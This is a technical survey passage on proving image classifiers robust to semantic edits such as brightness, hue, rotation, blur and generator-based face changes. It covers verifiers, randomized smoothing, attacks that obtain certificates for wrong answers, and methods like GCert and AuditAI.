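| AlexNet, ImageNet | lightness | 0.32 | 93% in 162 min | 3% in 180 min |

AlexNet, with about 600,000 neurons, is far larger than any network in the Semantify-NN experiments. Its certified brightness range of nearly 0.4 is about 12 times the common pixel budget of 8/255. In a separate test without time limits, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal parts. It took only 1.2 times as long as an idealised version that always used the best next width, so better predictions could speed it up only slightly, and any large improvement would have to come from the underlying verifier.

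These proofs take a lot of computation. The AlexNet runs used eight graphics processors, so certifying one photograph against brightening took about 17 processor-hours. Each proof covers changes in only one direction from the original, so darkening needs another proof. All the networks in the table had pixel training. The verifier couldn't handle AlexNet's usual max-pooling layers, so the network had convolutional layers instead.

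The experiments with Semantify-NN and VeeP also leave out combinations that attackers use. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack shifts hue and saturation together, but the only pair certified in either set of experiments was brightness and contrast. Each attribute added to a combination multiplies the number of parts to certify.

### General verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Because these methods pass the proof to a general verifier, they can benefit when general verifiers improve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It runs bound propagation on graphics processors, optimises the bounds by gradient steps, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Tools of the same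 kind also did best in 2025. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108 problems solved.

A problem counts as solved if the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. These are the winner's results on image classifiers under pixel noise.

| Networks | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
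| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its problems allow noise on only one pixel. The transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU, and their problem set excludes those that a basic verifier could solve easily. Even networks trained to be easy to verify can be hard. The winner solved 38 of 60 problems from such networks, in a set chosen to include many slow ones.

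Proofs also depend on the verifier's code being correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the judges counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. But the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose false proofs, because they had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that other software can check.

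None of the 2026 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is devoted to hue, saturation, lightness or contrast. MetaRoom, which comes close, covers a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. It gives the verifier separate limits for each pixel, which loses the connection between pixels, and the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool solved 99 of the 100 problems. Another benchmark puts a generative model that shears handwritten digits in front of a classifier. Six tools solved all 72 problems, though bounding a learned editor has its own difficulties. A third reuses some problems from an older CIFAR-10 benchmark on bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across a picture.

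A benchmark for colour edits would need little new tooling, because Semantify-NN's layers consist of weighted sums and ReLUs, which the leading tools already handle, and the contest already accepts networks with an editor in front.

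## Certifying by averaging over random edits

Bound propagation tracks an edit's effect through every layer of a network, so on large networks it is slow or gives loose bounds. Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many randomly changed copies of a picture, returns the most common answer, and derives a guarantee from how often that answer came up. It doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the classifier can have any size or design. But the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and it applies to the most common answer rather than to the original classifier's output.

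### The smoothing theorem

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take a base classifier f and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that f is most likely to give:

$$\bar f(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

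Suppose that f returns the top class with probability at least $p_A$ and any other class with probability at most $p_B$. Then $\bar f$ gives the same answer for every picture whose $\ell_2$ distance from x is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28. Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ is always safe and simplifies the radius to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

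The proof is easiest to follow with a single number, such as brightness, in place of the pixels. Suppose the noise is a random brightness shift with standard deviation 0.2, and f recognises the cat in at least 90% of the shifted pictures. An attacker brightens the picture by b before the smoothed classifier receives it. The random shifts now centre on b instead of 0, so bright settings become more likely and dark ones less likely. The density at a total shift t changes by the factor

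$$\exp\!\left(\frac{b\,t}{\sigma^2} - \frac{b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which grows with t. The attack therefore does the most damage if f's wrong answers all lie at the bright end, above t = 0.2 × 1.28. In that worst case, the probability of "cat" falls to $\Phi(1.28 - b/0.2)$, where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is 78% for b = 0.1, 61% for b = 0.2 and 50% for b = 0.256. No other arrangement of the wrong answers lowers it further, so "cat" keeps its majority for every shift up to about 0.26, in either direction.

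With many pixels, the same argument applies along the line from the original picture to the altered one. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the worst-case classifier would have the same probabilities.

For a neural network, the algorithm has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. It guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies, then counts how often f returns that class on 100,000 new ones. It uses the count to compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the limit is above one half, the algorithm puts it into the radius formula. Otherwise it abstains.

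The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if f assigns all n copies to the same class, the lower limit on $p_A$ is only $0.001^{1/n}$. In the brightness example, full agreement on 100 copies would certify shifts up to 0.30, and full agreement on 100,000 would certify shifts up to 0.76.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of photographs at an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5, and for 12% at a distance of 3. Adding dark glasses in the earlier example changed the picture by a distance of about 43. Pixel noise therefore doesn't help with most attribute edits, and the noise has to be added to the attribute settings instead.

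### When the theorem applies to an edit

The brightness example assumed that two edits in a row amount to one. The attacker applies the setting a, the smoothed classifier applies a random setting ε to the result, and the proof needs

$$G(G(x, a), \varepsilon) = G(x, a + \varepsilon).$$

Adding a constant to every pixel passes this test only if pixel values aren't clipped. With clipping, raising a pixel from 0.85 by 0.2 gives 1, and lowering it by 0.2 then gives 0.8 instead of 0.85. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) leaves clipping out of its brightness and contrast edits, whereas Semantify-NN's proofs include it. The *TSS* certificates therefore apply to an ordinary image file only if the edit pushes no pixel value below 0 or above 1.

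Li and colleagues call an edit resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other setting:

$$G(G(x, a), b) = G(x, \gamma_a(b)).$$

The function $\gamma_a$ must be smooth and one-to-one, with a derivative that is never zero. Gaussian blur qualifies because the squared radii add, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5. A blur setting can't be negative, so exponentially distributed noise suits it better than normal noise. At the same variance, exponential noise gave larger certified blurs on average on all three datasets tested. The hue shifts described earlier also qualify, since two successive rotations of the colour wheel equal one rotation by the sum of their angles, but *TSS* has no experiment on hue.

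Contrast and brightness together are resolvable, but their settings don't simply add. The joint edit is $e^k(x+b)$, and following it with a random edit (k′, b′) gives

$$e^{k+k'}\big(x + b + e^{-k}\,b'\big).$$

The attacker's contrast change rescales the brightness noise. If the attacker raises the contrast by a factor of 1.4, brightness noise with standard deviation 0.4 acts on the original picture like noise with standard deviation 0.29. The proof first bounds how far this narrower noise can lower the top class's probability, here from 0.9 to no less than 0.86, and then applies the usual argument about shifts with the narrower noise. If the noise in k also has standard deviation 0.4, the certificate covers brightening by up to 0.19 at this contrast, compared with 0.51 at the original contrast.

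### Rotation and interpolation error

Rotation isn't resolvable. The pixels of a rotated picture don't line up with the original grid, so software computes each new value from several neighbours. Two turns of 15° therefore give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30°. Li and colleagues treat this difference, the interpolation error, as pixel noise:

1. Rotate the picture to N evenly spaced angles that span the range.
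2. Compute an upper bound M on the $\ell_2$ distance between the picture at any angle in the range and the nearest of these N samples.
3. Smooth the classifier with pixel noise, and find the smallest certified radius R among the N samples.
4. If the N answers all agree with the answer on the original and M is less than R, the certificate covers every angle in the range, because each rotated picture lies inside one of the certified balls.

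M is a maximum over infinitely many angles, so measuring distances alone can't determine it. The algorithm places n test angles between each pair of neighbouring samples. It also uses the picture's pixel values to compute L, an upper limit on how fast the squared distance can change with the angle. If two neighbouring test angles are h apart and have squared distances u and v, the squared distance anywhere between them can't exceed (u + v)/2 + Lh.

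The finer angles require no calls to the classifier. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with N = 556 and n = 200, computing M took less than 2 seconds. The classifier runs only on the 556 samples, but it may need up to 10,000 noisy copies of each, which makes 5.6 million calls in the worst case. To reduce this, the algorithm moves on to the next angle as soon as it can show that R exceeds M, and stops trying to certify the picture at the first angle where it can't.

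Scaling works the same way, and in principle any edit that changes the pixels continuously does too. The difficulty is finding a limit L small enough to be useful.

### TSS on ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested 500 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly before any edit. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs for which the answer is both correct and certified over the whole range.

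| Edit | Range | Certified | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian blur | radius up to 6 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Translation | up to 100 pixels | 50.0 | 69.2 | 46.2 |
| Blur, translation, contrast and brightness | smaller ranges | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
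| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |

For brightness changes, the certified accuracy is within half a percentage point of the accuracy under attack, so the proof covers nearly every image that the classifier gets right under attack. Smoothing also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs only slightly, to 72.2%.

Smoothing is much less attractive for rotation and scaling. The pixel noise needed for these proofs lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2% for rotation and 50.8% for scaling. Under attack, the smoothed classifier did about as well as the ordinary network on rotated images and worse on rescaled ones, so the main benefit is the proof of robustness.

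The noise level can decide whether a range is certifiable at all. With translation noise of 20 pixels, Li and colleagues certified no photographs for shifts of up to 100 pixels, because even 100,000 unanimous answers give a certified radius of only 76 pixels at that noise level. With noise of 30 pixels, that maximum radius is 114 pixels, and certified accuracy rose to 50.0%.

*TSS* took between about 200 and 2,000 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph. VeeP used far more computing time, 17 processor-hours, for a similar range of brightening, though its proof was about the network itself. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 30°, *TSS* reached a certified accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 10.6% for DeepG.

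None of these certificates covers weather. On ImageNet photographs with the most severe simulated corruptions, such as fog, snow and frost, a classifier trained for the combined edit had an accuracy of 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method that provides no certificate.

### GSmooth: edits without a usable formula

Some edits are easy to run but hard to analyse. Zoom blur imitates a lens that zooms during the exposure, and applying it twice doesn't give another zoom blur. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate network to imitate such an edit and then certify the surrogate. It has the form

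$$G(x, a) = H\big(F_1(a) + F_2(x)\big).$$

$F_1$ turns the setting into a list of features, $F_2$ does the same for the picture, and $H$ turns the sum of the two into the edited picture.

Random settings alone aren't enough to smooth this edit. With one setting and a linear $F_1$, they move the sum of features back and forth along a single line, while an attacker's earlier edit may have moved it in other directions. GSmooth therefore adds a second kind of noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_2$, to every feature, in addition to the noise in the setting, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$. If $F_1(a) = A_1 a + b_1$, the certified radius is

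$$R = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{2M^*}, \qquad M^* = \sqrt{\sigma_1^{-2} + D^2\,\sigma_2^{-2}}, \qquad D = \max_a \big\|\partial_a F_2(G(x,a)) - A_1\big\|_2.$$

D measures how far the edit is from being additive. If D is zero, the certified radius is the same as in the original theorem. Suppose $\sigma_1$ is 0.25, $\sigma_2$ is 0.1, D is 0.4 and $p_A$ is 0.9. Then $M^*$ is 5.7, compared with 4 when D is zero, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.32 to 0.23. Stronger feature noise reduces this shrinkage but makes the picture harder to classify.

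The surrogate also only approximates the edit. Hao and colleagues prove that if its output is always within a small $\ell_2$ distance e of the true edit, the radius for the true edit is at least R(1 − Ce), where C doesn't depend on the classifier. Both e and D are maxima over a continuous range of settings. A search that missed the maximum would overstate the radius, so a strict proof needs a verified upper bound on each.

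The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Edit | Ordinary network under attack | Smoothed classifier under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 38.2 | 49.2 | 45.3 |
| Rotational blur | 33.1 | 45.0 | 39.7 |
| Defocus blur | 16.6 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

Certified accuracy for zoom blur was 44.6%. No earlier method in the comparison could certify any of these four edits. For rotations of up to 10°, which *TSS* can handle directly, GSmooth reached 65.6% certified accuracy, compared with 70.6% for *TSS*. All experiments used small images, and "true edit" means the software's blur, so the coverage error between that blur and a real lens's blur remains.

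### Learning the range from pairs of pictures

An editor can also learn a whole family of changes from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of pictures, such as the same room under two different lamps. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that takes the original picture x and a short random code z and produces an altered picture G(x, z). The attacker may use any code in a ball around the origin:

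$$S(x) = \{G(x, z) : \|z\|_2 \le r\}.$$

They propose two tests of such a set's quality. For worst-case robustness, the set should contain a close approximation of each real altered picture, which one checks by searching the ball for the code that best reproduces a real picture from the test data. For use as extra training data, real altered pictures should also be likely under random codes, which one checks by sampling.

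Wong and Kolter prove that ordinary training promotes both properties. The training objective penalises poor reconstructions and codes, inferred from both pictures of a pair, that would be improbable given the original alone. If both penalties are small enough, some code inside a ball of known size must closely reproduce the altered picture.

On CIFAR-10 pictures with common corruptions, the error was 0.005 for the best code and 0.029 on average for random ones. On photographs of rooms with changing light, the corresponding errors were 0.006 and 0.049. If these are mean squared errors on pixel values between 0 and 1, the best match with an error of 0.005 is typically off by 0.07 per value, more than twice the common pixel budget. A certificate for the learned set can then fail to cover the real corrupted picture.

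Neither test checks whether the set contains too much. A set of all possible images would pass the first test perfectly. The second test discourages very large sets, because they assign little probability to each image, but it doesn't check that a picture keeps its label.

Once a ball of codes defines the set, randomized smoothing can be applied to the codes instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter used it to certify models against corruptions and lighting changes, including models that segment scenes under varying light.

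The smoothed classifier averages over codes near the one that produced the altered picture, but a system that takes its input from a camera has only the picture. If it can't recover the original picture and its code exactly, it will average around some other point, where the certificate doesn't apply.

### Five attributes of a face

A ball of learned codes doesn't show which attribute may change by how much. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, use named directions instead. They take InterFaceGAN's latent directions for pose, age, gender, smile and glasses, and edit the faces that StyleGAN generates by moving along them. If $\delta_i$ is the movement along direction i and $\epsilon_i$ the largest movement allowed when only that attribute changes, the attacker must satisfy

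$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\epsilon_i}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

This is an ellipsoid, which accounts for the different scales of the attributes. An attacker who uses 60% of the limit on pose can still use up to 80% of the limit on age, but using all of that leaves no room to change any other attribute.

One attack follows the gradient and pulls the settings back to the ellipsoid whenever they leave it. Another looks for the smallest change that makes the system fail to recognise the person. Pérez and colleagues rank the attributes' importance by comparing how much of each successful change goes into each direction, then test whether the ranking is statistically reliable. The ranking describes latent directions, so entanglement can still distort it.

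Measuring each $\delta_i$ as a fraction of its limit turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius 1, so the smoothing theorem applies directly. With noise of 0.5 in these units and a top-class probability of 0.9, the certificate reaches 64% of the limit on any single attribute. Covering the whole ellipsoid would take a probability of about 0.977.

Pérez and colleagues combine their ellipsoid with randomized smoothing to describe how far the attributes of a face can vary without changing the system's answer. The result is meaningful only if the limits $\epsilon_i$ are tight enough that viewers still see the same person.

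The certificates concern generated faces whose codes are known. For a real photograph, they would cover only edits of its reconstruction.

Averaging over generated pictures doesn't produce a certificate by itself. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classifies radar images of vehicles by generating ten views from other angles and taking a majority vote. Under a pixel attack that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, the vote was correct 94.2% of the time. This robustness is measured but not certified, because nothing limits how much the generated views can change when an attacker alters the input. In the paper's procedure, the attack alters the radar image before the generator runs, and an attacker who also optimised through the generator might do better.

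### The cost of a smoothed classifier

On 2019 hardware, computing a pixel certificate for one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate is much faster because it needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can exploit the abstentions by making a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. This can bring the top two classes so close that the system often can't determine which one leads. At an automatic passport gate, this wouldn't let an impostor through, but it could hold up the queue.

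The operator also has to deploy the smoothed classifier, because a single call to f has no guarantee, even on a picture with a large certified radius. In the brightness example, f may be wrong on 10% of the shifted pictures, and an attacker who can submit one of those directly to f will get a wrong classification.

An ordinary network is rarely trained on strongly edited pictures, so its answers on them may be too inconsistent to certify anything. Cohen et al. and Li et al. both train the base classifier on randomly changed pictures.

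### Certificates for wrong answers

An attacker can obtain a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed this in *Breaking certified defenses* with their Shadow Attack, which changes many pixels smoothly and avoids strong shifts of colour. The changes are large in $\ell_2$ distance but hard to see. They move the image deep into the region of a wrong class, where nearly all noisy copies get the same wrong label and the certified radius is large.

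The theorem allows this because it guarantees only that the answer stays constant near the input picture, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose the original photograph and the altered one get different answers, each with a certified radius of 0.5. The answer is constant within each certified region, so the two regions can't overlap, and the attacker must have moved the picture by at least 1.0. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, that is 0.0026 per value, less than one step of an 8-bit image file. A change too small to see can therefore exceed the certified radius.

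*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack that finds the regions of a photograph that matter most to the classifier, follows the outlines of objects there, and alters only those pixels. The attack averages the gradient over noisy copies, which favours changes that fool the classifier across those copies. In the paper's examples, it needed much smaller $\ell_2$ changes than the Shadow Attack and often obtained a larger certified radius than the original photograph had. It also worked against DensePure, which removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying and was the most resistant of the three defences tested. Making the system certify a class of the attacker's choice was possible but harder.

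Certificates can also guide an attack. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses the certified radius to work out how much the attacker must change the image, since no smaller change can alter the model's answer. Its attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

Certificates over attributes have the same limitation. Suppose an attacker adds noise to a picture of a face until a system that certifies brightness shifts of up to 0.26 identifies it as someone else. The system may correctly certify that no shift in that range changes the wrong name. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem because the researchers know the correct labels and know that the pictures are unaltered. An operator who receives a picture from a stranger knows neither, so a large certified radius is no evidence that the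 answer is right or that the picture is unaltered.

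## Certifying edits made by a generative model

Randomized smoothing can certify changes to a face's smile or glasses, but only for a smoothed classifier and only with a stated confidence. A deterministic proof about the original classifier is possible because a generative model is itself a network. Feeding the generator's output into the classifier gives one larger network that takes a latent code and returns the classifier's scores. If z is the code of a photograph and n is the latent direction for glasses, the verifier has to show that

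$$m\big(\mathrm{Gen}(z + t\,n)\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T.$$

Mohapatra and colleagues put their colour layers in front of a classifier in the same way, but those layers computed a known formula. A generator has many more layers, and their weights are learned in training.

As t increases, the generated pictures trace a curve through pixel space. Ordinary bound propagation encloses this curve in a convex set, which also contains averages of the pictures, like the average of the two rotated 3s that looked like an 8. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, give the example of a turning head, where the average of the first and last pictures is a meaningless double exposure.

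### Following a line exactly

ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), follows the curve itself instead of using convex sets. It works when the latent codes form a straight segment and the network consists of linear layers and ReLUs. Along a straight segment, the input to each ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. Between crossings, the layer is linear and maps straight segments to straight segments. ExactLine splits the segment at the crossings, passes the endpoints through the layer, and repeats this for the next layer. After the last layer, the difference between any two class scores is a linear function of t on each piece, so the method can find every point where the prediction changes.

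Suppose the generator outputs a single pixel with the value max(0, 2t − 1), for t between 0 and 1, and the classifier's margin is 0.5 minus that value. The ReLU's input crosses zero at t = 0.5, so ExactLine splits the segment there. On the first half, the pixel stays at 0 and the margin at 0.5. On the second half, the margin falls linearly from 0.5 to −0.5, reaching zero at t = 0.75. The prediction therefore stays the same for t below 0.75, or 75% of the segment, and changes above it.

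The number of pieces can grow quickly, because a layer with N ReLUs can cut each piece into as many as N + 1 parts, and the next layer can cut all of those again. Verifying a whole region of codes exactly is still far harder, since a single layer can have up to $2^N$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. In practice, the number of pieces stays manageable for ordinary classifiers, but generators bend the segment much more, and better generators bend it more than poor ones.

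### ApproxLine

Mirman and colleagues' own method, ApproxLine, gives up some exactness to keep the number of pieces manageable. When a chain of connected pieces has more than 1,000 points, ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring pieces with boxes. Each box consists of one interval per neuron, wide enough to cover the pieces it replaces. The longer pieces stay exact, because boxing them would lose much more precision.

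Each piece or box has a weight equal to its share of the original segment. At the end, a box counts as safe if the margin is positive everywhere in it, unsafe if the margin is negative everywhere, and undecided otherwise. In the one-pixel example, suppose ApproxLine had boxed the part between t = 0.7 and t = 0.8. The pixel ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 there and the margin from −0.1 to 0.1, so the box is undecided. The safe share of the segment is then certain to be between 70% and 80%, whereas random samples would give only an estimate.

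Mirman and colleagues tested the method on 64-by-64-pixel images of celebrity faces. The generator had 74,128 neurons and the classifier, which detects 40 attributes, had 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, they bounded how much of the line segment between the two photographs' codes kept those attributes. The upper and lower bounds on the average share differed by less than 0.002, and computing them took under 30 seconds. Exact computation often ran out of memory, and random sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute. Three convex methods failed to prove anything; one was tested on these faces and two on handwritten digits.

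The researchers turned a head by encoding a photograph and its mirror image and following the line between the two codes. None of the 40 attributes describes the direction of the face, so no answer should change during the turn. In the worst case they report, they proved that 32 of the 40 answers stayed the same throughout.

They also added a moustache to one face by moving its code along a latent direction. This time 30 of the 40 answers were provably stable, including those for "bald" and "young". The answer for "no beard" stayed the same over between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path and changed over the rest, about a sixth.

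Those limits are very tight, but they don't show which network was at fault. Men with moustaches often have beards, so the generator may have drawn some beard too, and the detector may have been right to change its answer. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that, if one trusts neither network, the result measures only whether the two agree. In any case, an attacker needs only one setting from the remaining sixth to succeed.

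### GCert

Moving along the line between two photographs changes everything that differs between them, not just the attribute of interest. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) point out that faces on the line between two poses may change gender, and that the line between an image and a copy rotated by 30° may include one rotated by 90°. Their system, GCert, instead moves along a single latent direction and requires independence and continuity.

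Independence means that each edit changes one attribute without changing the others. GCert computes the generator's Jacobian $J$, a matrix that describes how fast each pixel changes with each entry of the latent code. It separates $J^{\top}J$ into a low-rank part and noise, then extracts perpendicular directions from the low-rank part. GCert found about 35 directions that change the image for large face images, but only two to four for CIFAR-10 images. For a local edit, such as opening the eyes, GCert takes a direction that changes the eyes and keeps only the component that leaves the rest of the image unchanged.

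Perpendicular directions don't guarantee independent attributes, because a single direction could still add glasses and wrinkles together. The Jacobian also describes only small changes around one picture, so a direction that changes only the nose at first may affect the whole face as the change grows. Yuan and colleagues measured independence for shifts, rotations and changes of scale, but for faces they rely on sample pictures.

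Continuity means that pictures change steadily along the segment. For some constant C, every two codes must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{C}\,\|z-z'\| \;\le\; d\big(\mathrm{Gen}(z),\mathrm{Gen}(z')\big) \;\le\; C\,\|z-z'\|,$$

where d is the difference in meaning between two pictures. To encourage this, Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator with an extra penalty. With what looks like a sign error corrected, it is

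$$\big\|\lambda\,\mathrm{Gen}(z_1) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Gen}(z_0) - \mathrm{Gen}(z_\lambda)\big\|,$$

where $z_\lambda$ lies a fraction λ of the way from $z_0$ to $z_1$. This penalty is zero when every intermediate picture is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the end pictures, which for a turning head would be a double exposure. The generator's usual training loss has to counteract this by rewarding realistic pictures. It seems to have worked for simple movements: in 10,000 checks of shifted, rotated, rescaled and sheared objects, no intermediate picture went beyond the range set by the two ends.

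Yuan and colleagues claim that their method, GCert, provides the first complete certification of edits such as weather and facial changes. The claim holds for the images the generator produces. ExactLine finds every change in prediction if the generator and the classifier contain only linear layers and ReLUs, and GCert replaces the generator's curved output layer with ReLUs to meet this condition.

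They also argue that the segment contains every picture the intended edit could produce and no others. This doesn't follow from their two conditions, because a generator can change its pictures smoothly and still be unable to draw a particular pair of glasses. The conditions also conflict, because continuity requires every move in the latent space to change the picture, while the method for finding independent directions assumes that some moves don't.

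On small networks, the complete proofs took one to four seconds per handwritten digit. A three-layer, fully connected classifier gave the same answer for rotations of up to 41.1° on average. A six-layer, mostly convolutional classifier, trained on digits with similar changes, did so for rotations of up to 90.0°.

For face matching, Yuan and colleagues used a later version of ApproxLine to bound the safe share of each segment. They tested 100 pairs of photographs, editing one face in each pair. The matching network had to give the same answer after the edit about whether the photographs showed the same person.

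| Edit to one face | Safe share, lower bound (%) | Safe share, upper bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the head | 97.6 | 100 |
| Hair colour | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| Nose size | 90.3 | 95.2 |
| Opening or closing the eyes, or adding glasses | 60.3 | 69.7 |

They also certified a network that chooses a steering angle from dashcam pictures of 256 by 128 pixels. Proofs succeeded for 97.5% of 500 pictures in light rain and 70.9% in heavy rain, and for 96.2% in light fog and 61.7% in heavy fog. The verifier was incomplete, so some failures may reflect loose bounds rather than wrong steering.

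Such proofs are hard to judge by their tightness, as a comparison with DeepG shows. For rotations of up to 30°, GCert's range for each pixel was 0.075 wide on average, compared with 0.120 for DeepG. But DeepG's ranges provably contain every image that the rotation formula can produce, while GCert's cover only the images its generator produces. GCert's ranges could be narrower because its method avoids DeepG's looseness or because its generator misses some real rotations.

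### Regions of latent codes

A verifier that follows a line through the latent space covers changes to one attribute, or to several in a fixed mixture. If several attributes can vary separately, the verifier has to cover a region of latent codes, usually with bounds.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes work with Haoze Wu and others in which a generative model learns from data how images change under a real shift in conditions. A verifier then checks the classifier over a range of the generative model's settings. Many generators contain sigmoids, S-shaped functions that map any number to between 0 and 1, and straight-line bounds fit a sigmoid only loosely.

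Their solver starts with a loose enclosure and tightens it only where needed. It searches for a counterexample and might find one in which a sigmoid receives 2 and returns 0.5. The true output for 2 is 0.88, so this counterexample is false. The solver then adds straight-line bounds that rule out the point and searches again. Robey reports the largest ranges verified this way for classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

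*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) uses latent-variable models, which are generative models whose codes capture changes such as pose and viewpoint. Hanspal and Lomuscio add an invertible encoding head to the classifier to avoid bounding a large decoder, so image size has much less effect on how long a proof takes.

### AuditAI

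*Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) carries out its proof on latent codes rather than images. In its system, AuditAI, an encoder turns a photograph into a latent code, and the classifier's remaining layers predict the label from that code. A generator turns the same codes into images so that people can see what each code represents. The verifier bounds only the layers after the code, so it doesn't have to expand a few numbers into thousands of pixels.

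AuditAI trains the classifier to be easy to verify, using the loss

$$L_{\mathrm{task}} + \gamma L_{\mathrm{spec}} + \delta L_{\mathrm{gen}}.$$

$L_{\mathrm{task}}$ rewards correct answers, $L_{\mathrm{spec}}$ penalises a poor worst-case bound over the allowed codes, and $L_{\mathrm{gen}}$ trains the generative model. The table gives the verified error, the percentage of test pictures for which AuditAI couldn't prove the correct answer. The columns show the allowed change to the code as a share of each dataset's reference size.

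| Task and edit | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ImageNet classes, variation within a class | 20 | 51 | 57 | 89 |
| Chest X-rays, detecting pneumonia | 2 | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| Faces, detecting glasses while the pose changes | 1 | 20 | 37 | 48 |
| Faces, detecting glasses while the expression changes | 1 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| Towers, detecting vegetation while clouds change | 2 | 14 | 32 | 44 |
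| Towers, detecting vegetation while brightness changes | 1 | 18 | 35 | 49 |

Bharadhwaj and colleagues say in their introduction that, at a verified accuracy of 88% on ImageNet, AuditAI tolerates pixel changes 25% larger than training against pixel noise does. In their experiments, however, they report a 20% improvement at a verified error of 88%, which would mean that only 12% of the images were verified.

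A more basic problem is that the proof covers codes, while the deployed system receives photographs. If someone adds clouds to a photograph, the proof applies only if the encoder gives the new picture a code inside the proved range, and nothing guarantees that it will. AuditAI's users are supposed to encode each new picture and check that the relevant part of its code falls within an overall range computed from averages over the training pictures. A picture can pass this check even if its code isn't close to any code that has a proof.

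A study in which online workers tried to pick the real X-ray from a pair of one real and one generated helps to set a sensible range for the size of the edits. The workers did little better than chance for changes of up to 50% of the reference size, but were right more than 70% of the time at 200%. Within the range that looked realistic, AuditAI could not certify 12% to 14% of the X-rays.

Online workers can't usually tell whether an X-ray still shows pneumonia. A separate classifier, trained on real patients' X-rays, correctly classified 85% of the generated pictures at the smallest range and 75% at the full reference size. Some pictures may therefore have stopped matching their labels as the range widened.

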